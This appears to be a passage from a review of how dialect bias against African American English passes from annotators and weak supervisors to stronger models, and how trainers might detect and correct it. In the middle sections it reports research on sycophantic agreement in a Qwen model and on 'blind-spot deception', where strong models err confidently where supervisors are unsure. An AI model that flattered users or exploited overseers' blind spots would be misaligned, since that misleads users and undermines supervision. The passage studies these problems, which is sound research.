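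These experiments did not test dialect, but pretraining also puts AAE at a disadvantage. Elle found that nine base models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, all predicted AAE text less well than its standard equivalent, giving each AAE token a probability about 43% lower on average. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that annotators favour answers to which base models assign high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. If this also applies to dialect, annotators add to the disadvantage from pretraining. Mire and colleagues add that preference datasets contain little AAE, so a reward model has few examples from which to learn how to judge it.

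Both sources probably contribute, but no study appears to have separated them for AAE. Training reward models on increasing numbers of comparisons from the same annotators could do this. As the data grow, bias from pretraining should fade, leaving the bias in the annotators' choices. Even a perfect reward model would not remove all the influence of pretraining, because the second model's old probabilities also come from pretraining.

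### Confident mistakes where the supervisor is unsure

The strong model can also make errors on examples where its supervisor is uncertain. Osooli and colleagues studied this with two human preference datasets about harmful and harmless answers, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. They trained a weak model on a third of the human choices, had it relabel another third, trained a strong model on the new labels, and kept the last third for testing. Each model learned either by imitating preferred answers or by reinforcement learning with a reward model.

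For each test pair, the researchers scored a model's confidence in the answer that people preferred from 0 to 1, based on how much more probability the model assigned to that answer than to the other. A score below 0.5 is an error. The weak model's blind spots are the pairs where its score is close to 0.5 (between 0.25 and 0.75). The researchers counted how many of the strong model's errors were in these blind spots and had a strong-model score below 0.25. They call this "blind-spot deception", although it requires no intent to deceive.

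| Weak model's training | Strong model's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | Imitation | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Imitation | Reward | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reward | Imitation | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reward | Reward | 45.7% | 7.3% |

In all four comparisons, a strong model trained with a reward made a larger share of its errors this way than one trained by imitation. The variance of the strong model's confidence (how widely its scores were spread) was the best predictor of blind-spot deception, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the eight cases and 0.89 without the extreme case of 45.7%. How closely the two models' scores moved together was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.60 that was not statistically significant.

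The link with variance is partly built into the measure, since a model whose scores all lie near 0.5 cannot have any below 0.25. Variance also did not identify the worst case on HH-RLHF, where the strong model with the highest variance had a rate of 7.3% and another had 16.2%. Osooli and colleagues call the results exploratory because they come from eight cases and one family of models.

Their measure would also miss much of the bias against AAE. It counts only errors where the supervisor is unsure, but a supervisor with a consistent bias may be confident and wrong. If the strong model confidently repeats such a mistake, the measure does not count it.

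## How can a trainer find and correct the bias?

A trainer with several supervisors might look for bias by checking where they disagree. This finds errors that only some of them make, but not an error they all share. Suppose one supervisor gives a post in African American English (AAE) a toxicity score of 0.7 and another gives it 0.5. The difference is 0.2 whether the true score is 0.6 or 0.1. If it is 0.1, both scores are at least 0.4 too high, but the trainer can't tell that by comparing them.

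### What unlabelled posts cannot reveal

Li and Cai use a small example to show that this blind spot can change what a trainer ought to do. Each post has three features, u, z and v, which take the values +1 and −1 independently and with equal probability. Two supervisors score the posts:

supervisor 1: 2u + z + v

supervisor 2: −2u + z − v

The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z from supervisor 1 and −2u + z from supervisor 2. The true score is ½u + v in world A and the opposite, −½u − v, in world B. A trainer who doesn't have the true scores sees the same posts, supervisors and students in both worlds.

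| | World A | World B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor 1's average squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of a student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Best weight for supervisor 1 when combining the two | 5/8 | 3/8 |

In world A, the trainer should use supervisor 1's scores as they are, because training a student on them adds error. In world B, the student is clearly better than supervisor 1. Li and Cai prove that without true scores, any rule for telling the two worlds apart is wrong at least half the time in one of them. Adding more unlabelled posts or training more students does not help.

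Agreement between supervisors can be more informative if their errors are unrelated. With at least three such supervisors, a trainer could work out how to weight them, apart from one unknown scale factor. But annotators who all misread African American English in the same way don't meet this condition. Agreement between supervisor and student may also reflect errors the two models share, as Osooli and colleagues point out.

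### The cost of trusted labels

Trusted labels resolve the ambiguity, sometimes cheaply. In the example, the true score multiplied by v is always positive in world A and always negative in world B, so one error-free label is enough. Real labels contain noise, and real differences are smaller. Li and Cai show that the number of trusted labels needed to decide whether a student will beat its supervisor grows in proportion to

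σ² / γ²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the trusted labels and γ is the margin, meaning how far the student is from merely matching its supervisor. Halving the margin quadruples the number of labels.

The number of labels needed also depends on how many separate questions the trainer has to settle with them. In simulations, Li and Cai allowed a 10% chance of getting at least one decision wrong. When the question was the same for every supervisor, about 100 to 110 labels were enough, whether there were 2 supervisors or 256. When the questions were unrelated, the number rose from 175 labels for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256. Choosing how to weight the supervisors similarly requires more labels as the number of directions that the unlabelled data leave unresolved grows, not as the number of features the student has grows.

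These totals come from linear students and synthetic data, so they aren't a reliable guide to how many labels a toxicity classifier needs. Another of the paper's results, that random sampling can miss a rare group altogether, applies more widely. If posts of some kind make up a share p of the data, n random labels will include none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if harmless posts with a reclaimed word make up 0.5% of the data, 200 random labels will miss them all 37% of the time. A trainer should therefore sample from each group separately when choosing posts for trusted labelling.

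### A practical test

To find out whether a student has inherited, amplified or corrected a dialect bias, a trainer can set aside some posts and do the following:

1. Sample AAE posts and other posts from ordinary traffic, because searching for swear words leaves very few harmless AAE posts.
2. Ask several people who know the dialect to label every post, and keep the posts they agree are harmless.
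3. Ask the usual supervisors to label the same posts in the usual way, and calculate the false positive rate gap in their labels.
4. Run the trained student on these posts and calculate its gap.

The audits of finished systems lacked the third step. Posts on which the knowledgeable annotators disagree belong in a separate set.

A trainer can also control for content by using matched pairs, each made up of an AAE post and a standard English version with the same meaning. Both versions need to use the same words for social groups, because replacing a minority group with a majority one changes what the post means. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people write the standard versions and recruiting AAE speakers or experts as annotators. Suppose a student flags only the AAE version in 60 pairs and only the standard version in 20. If dialect made no difference, those 80 pairs would split about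 evenly.

The test needs enough harmless posts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two false positive rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For rates of 15% and 10%, this formula gives 683 posts per group and a slightly more exact one gives 686, so about 690 is a sensible target. For rates of 30% and 10%, about 60 per group are enough. If harmless AAE posts make up 5% of traffic, a random sample would need about 13,800 posts to include 690 of them, which is another reason to sample by group.

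Checking whether the student has changed a gap in its labels takes more data than detecting the gap. With 690 posts per group and error rates like these, the test could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more if the student and the annotators made unrelated mistakes. So 690 posts per group could be enough to detect a 5-point gap in the labels but might be too few to show that the student had removed it.

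### Hiding the dialect from the student

If a student cannot tell which posts are in AAE, it cannot treat them differently. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to achieve this with adversarial training. Their model has an encoder, which turns a tweet into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which uses those numbers to predict toxicity. After ordinary training, they added an adversary that tries to predict the tweet's dialect from the same numbers. Training then alternates between improving the adversary and changing the encoder to defeat it. For the encoder and classifier, the loss is

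α × (toxicity loss) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's guess from 50%).

Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, so most of the weight goes to hiding the dialect. They trained one model on the Founta dataset and another on the Davidson dataset. They tested each model on AAE tweets from its own dataset and on 20,000 tweets from Blodgett's AAE collection. They assumed all the tweets in that collection were harmless.

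| Training data | Test tweets | False positives before | False positives after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founta | AAE tweets from Founta | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta | Blodgett's collection | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Davidson | AAE tweets from Davidson | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson | Blodgett's collection | 23.7% | 24.3% |

The Founta model improved but lost about one point of accuracy, while the Davidson model got slightly worse. Annotators had marked 97% of the AAE tweets in the Davidson test set as toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones, so the rise in the false positive rate from 38.3% to 42.6% amounts to about two tweets. But the larger test also showed no benefit. The model had almost no examples of harmless AAE to learn from in training. Xia and colleagues did not report false positives for other tweets, so it isn't clear how much the gap between groups changed, even for the Founta model.

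The encoder also never fully removed information about dialect. The adversary's accuracy at identifying dialect fell by 2 to 10 points, and accuracy on toxicity dropped sharply when training continued beyond six to eight passes. Some words signal both AAE and abuse, so a model cannot ignore them without becoming less accurate at detecting abuse. Dialect information would probably be even harder to remove from a strong pretrained student, because it has many more ways to recognise a dialect.

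Halevy and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave AAE its own classifier. If a general BERT classifier marks a tweet as toxic and the dialect software identifies it as AAE, a second BERT model makes the final decision. They first trained that second model on unlabelled tweets by African American writers, then on the AAE tweets in the toxicity dataset. On the Founta data, false positives for AAE fell from 22.9% to 18.3%. The test set contained only about 17 harmless AAE tweets, so the drop amounts to less than one tweet per run, averaged over ten training runs. The combined system still marked AAE tweets as toxic 3.2 times as often as other tweets.

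The researchers reviewed 17 tweets in African American English that the system had apparently misclassified in one run, and concluded that the original annotators had mislabeled six of them. Testing a remedy against the original labels therefore understates how well it works, because some correct predictions are counted as errors.

### Correcting the labels

Zhou and colleagues used the Founta dataset and RoBERTa-large, a pretrained classifier, to compare methods that change the training with one that changes the labels. One of the methods that change the training fits RoBERTa-large alongside a simple model whose only inputs are dialect scores. Training uses the two models' combined predictions, so RoBERTa-large improves them less by learning whatever dialect alone can predict. The trainer then discards the simple model.

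The other methods filter the data down to a third of its size. AFLite removes examples that simple classifiers label correctly, on the theory that such examples contain shortcuts. DataMaps sorts examples into "easy", "ambiguous" and "hard" subsets by how confidently and consistently a model predicts their labels during training.

The researchers relabelled tweets with the translation method described earlier, which changes an AAE tweet's label from toxic to harmless if a classifier does not flag its translation as toxic. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets, or 12%. The last column of the table shows the difference between the shares of tweets each classifier flagged for self-reported African American and white authors.

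| Training data or method | Correlation between AAE and toxic labels | False positives on AAE tweets | Gap by author's race (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original data | 0.41 | 16.8% | 5.4 |
| Trained alongside a dialect-only model | – | 16.1% | 5.1 |
| Random third | 0.40 | 16.7% | 5.0 |
| AFLite | 0.36 | 16.8% | 4.3 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 0.30 | 16.0% | 5.4 |
| DataMaps, hard | 0.29 | 13.7% | 5.3 |
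| DataMaps, easy | 0.53 | 19.5% | 7.8 |
| Relabelled | 0.35 | 12.7% | 3.7 |

Relabelling did best on both measures of the classifier's behaviour, even though the hard subset had a weaker correlation between African American English (AAE) and toxic labels. Weakening that correlation is evidently not enough. Filtering doesn't correct the labels of the examples it keeps. If annotators called a friendly AAE tweet toxic, the wrong label may be what makes the tweet hard to learn, so the hard subset could retain many of these errors. That would explain why the classifier trained on it made fewer false positives, judged by the original labels, but barely narrowed the racial gap.

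Relabelling also helps in theory, because the translation supplies the neighbour that a mislabelled AAE post otherwise lacks. But it removed only about a third of the gap by race, and it introduced new errors. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% on average; at that rate, about 150 of the 954 changes were wrong. GPT-3, which produced the translations, had probably been trained on little AAE, and the classifier that judged them had been trained on the biased labels. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in practice. Annotators who know AAE could relabel the posts more reliably, and showing ordinary annotators the dialect with an explanation of its vocabulary is a cheaper partial fix.

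A trainer should correct the labels before enforcing fairness during training. A fairness penalty helped with income predictions, where the labels were true. But if annotators marked harmless posts as toxic, a penalty on false positives would miss those posts. *GFLC* (2025), a study of label correction, cites earlier work by Wang and colleagues in which label noise left some fairness-aware algorithms more biased than ordinary ones.

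### Describing the flawed evaluator

Trainers can also leave the labels as they are and tell the model how the labels went wrong. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) adds a description of the evaluator behind the feedback to each training prompt. After training, the prompt instead describes an ideal evaluator that the model has never encountered. This is meant to make the model link biased behaviour to the biased evaluator instead of adopting it in general. A related technique, inoculation prompting, adds text justifying the unwanted behaviour to training prompts, so that the model doesn't produce the behaviour when the text is absent.

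In one experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on slanted political writing, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with the slant named in each prompt. They then tested the model with the label "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training, and used another language model to judge whether the responses treated opposing views even-handedly.

| Model | Even-handed responses |
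| --- | --- |
| Before training | 82.0% |
| Trained without labels | 49.8% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% |

The results with shuffled labels rule out the possibility that any extra text in the prompt would have helped. Correct labels recovered just under half of the performance lost to biased training, so leaving out the biased data would have been better. But that is an option only when the model already does the task well. The judge came from the same model family as the model that wrote the training texts, which may have affected the scores.

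The other experiment concerned sycophancy. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to say whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. If the answer was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s measured how much the evaluator liked agreement and varied from 0.5 to 1.5. A model that didn't know s therefore had little to gain from correcting the user. When the prompts stated s in training and set it to zero afterwards, the model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% when the training prompts didn't state s. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, of which six worked well and three produced models that were still sycophantic.

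Nobody appears to have tried this with toxicity labels, and dialect bias may be a harder case. The political training data leaned in both directions, so "unbiased" lay somewhere in the middle, and some evaluators in the arithmetic task rewarded honesty more than agreement. If all annotators over-flag AAE, the data contain no such contrast, and the model has to work out from the description alone what a better annotator would say. Mixing labels from annotators who did and did not know the dialect would give it something to compare. The trainer also has to know about the bias to describe it.

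### Trusting the student over its labels

The confidence loss and retraining on confident examples both give the student's judgement some weight against the annotators' labels. Suppose those labels have a false positive rate gap of 20 points, and a trainer replaces a random half of them with the student's own. If the student's labels have a gap of 6 points, the mixture has a gap of 13. If the student's gap is 34 points, the mixture has a gap of 27, so the labels are more biased than before.

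There is good evidence that a pretrained model's own judgement can be accurate. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that several methods that need no labels have matched training on true labels. It explains these methods as a search for coherent answers, meaning answers that are most probable together under the pretrained model. But prejudiced answers can also be coherent. If a model reads AAE as slightly hostile, marking every AAE post as toxic may be more coherent than marking only some of them.

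*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) describes a method that starts with unreliable example answers written by people, replaces an answer with the model's own when comparison feedback favours the model's, and retrains the model from scratch. This worked better than direct preference optimization, a common way of training on comparisons, both with simulated supervisors and with people working under time pressure. The method relies on these comparisons to choose replacements, so a bias shared by the people making them would probably survive.

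Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, explain why the student's own bias tends to remain. In their theory, a pretrained model gives a starting probability to each of several ways of answering. The supervisor's labels shift these probabilities, and the model then writes new labels. Suppose a student starts with an 80% probability of reading AAE as hostile, and labels from people who know the dialect favour a friendly reading by three to one. The odds of a hostile reading fall from 4:1 to 4:3, which is still a 57% probability. More labels would reduce this bias, but under general conditions some error remains in the theory however much data the trainer has. Training directly on the weak labels also leaves an error. Somerstep and colleagues prove that an idealised procedure could remove both errors, but they do not consider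 it practical.

A pretrained model's labels may also track a different feature from the one the trainer asked about. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that draw labels from a model without supervision, or with labels only for an easier task. When they asked whether news-site comments were sexually explicit, and some comments were also toxic, the labels from all but one method matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. With political statements, most methods labelled by political leaning when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Adding a character who agreed with one of two maths solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by over 10 points, while changing the tense usually lowered it by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the methods find whichever feature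 stands out most to the model.

This is partly good news for toxicity, which stands out, but the model's concept of toxicity may already include dialect. Combining several predictors helped only sometimes. Canavan and colleagues note that the confidence loss works on similar principles, but they did not test it or other weak-to-strong methods. They also found that the methods assigned nearly as high confidence to political opinions as to maths solutions, so high confidence would be a poor way to separate clear posts from ones that people legitimately dispute.

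*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, which the model had not already learned. When the model labelled its own data, it did no better than chance. A platform's unusual rule about reclaimed slurs could be equally hard for a student to find without labels. The same paper treats guessing a blog writer's gender as a task on which pretrained models far exceed people. Information about a writer's group can therefore be very easy for a student to find, even when people hardly notice it.

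Repeatedly training a model on its own output can strengthen a bias before other problems appear. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on professional biographies. They then ran five rounds in which the model continued the openings of real biographies and was trained on the results. They scored the difference in how well it recognised men's and women's occupations. After one round, this score had risen from 13.2 to 15.8, although accuracy at naming occupations had risen slightly and general knowledge had barely changed. After five rounds, the score was 19.4 and general knowledge had clearly suffered too. When the model instead wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the score peaked at 18.8 in the second round, then returned almost to its starting point as accuracy fell. The model was small and generated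 text, not labels, so the study is better evidence that feedback loops are risky than of how a strong toxicity classifier would behave.

A trainer can use trusted labels, rather than the student, to decide which of the supervisor's labels to believe. *Trust Functions* trains a network on questions with known answers to estimate whether each of the supervisor's labels is right. In one test, a 13-billion-parameter student reached 74.7% accuracy after training on randomly chosen labels from the supervisor, 80.9% after training on the labels the network rated most likely to be right, and 81.2% after training on true labels. The network also worked on new sets of questions in the same format but did worse when the format changed. The study measured overall accuracy, not accuracy by group. For toxicity, the known answers would have to come from people who understand African American English (AAE),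 because a network trained on the original annotators' answers would learn to rate biased labels as correct.

Before using any method that relies on the student's judgement, a trainer can have the untrained student label the posts from the practical test. This takes almost no extra work once the trusted labels exist. If the student's gap is clearly smaller than the annotators', it is reasonable to give its judgement more weight, at least for the kinds of post in the test. If the gap is larger, the trainer should spend the remaining budget on relabelling AAE posts, leaving out the test posts so that they can still be used to check whether the relabelling worked.
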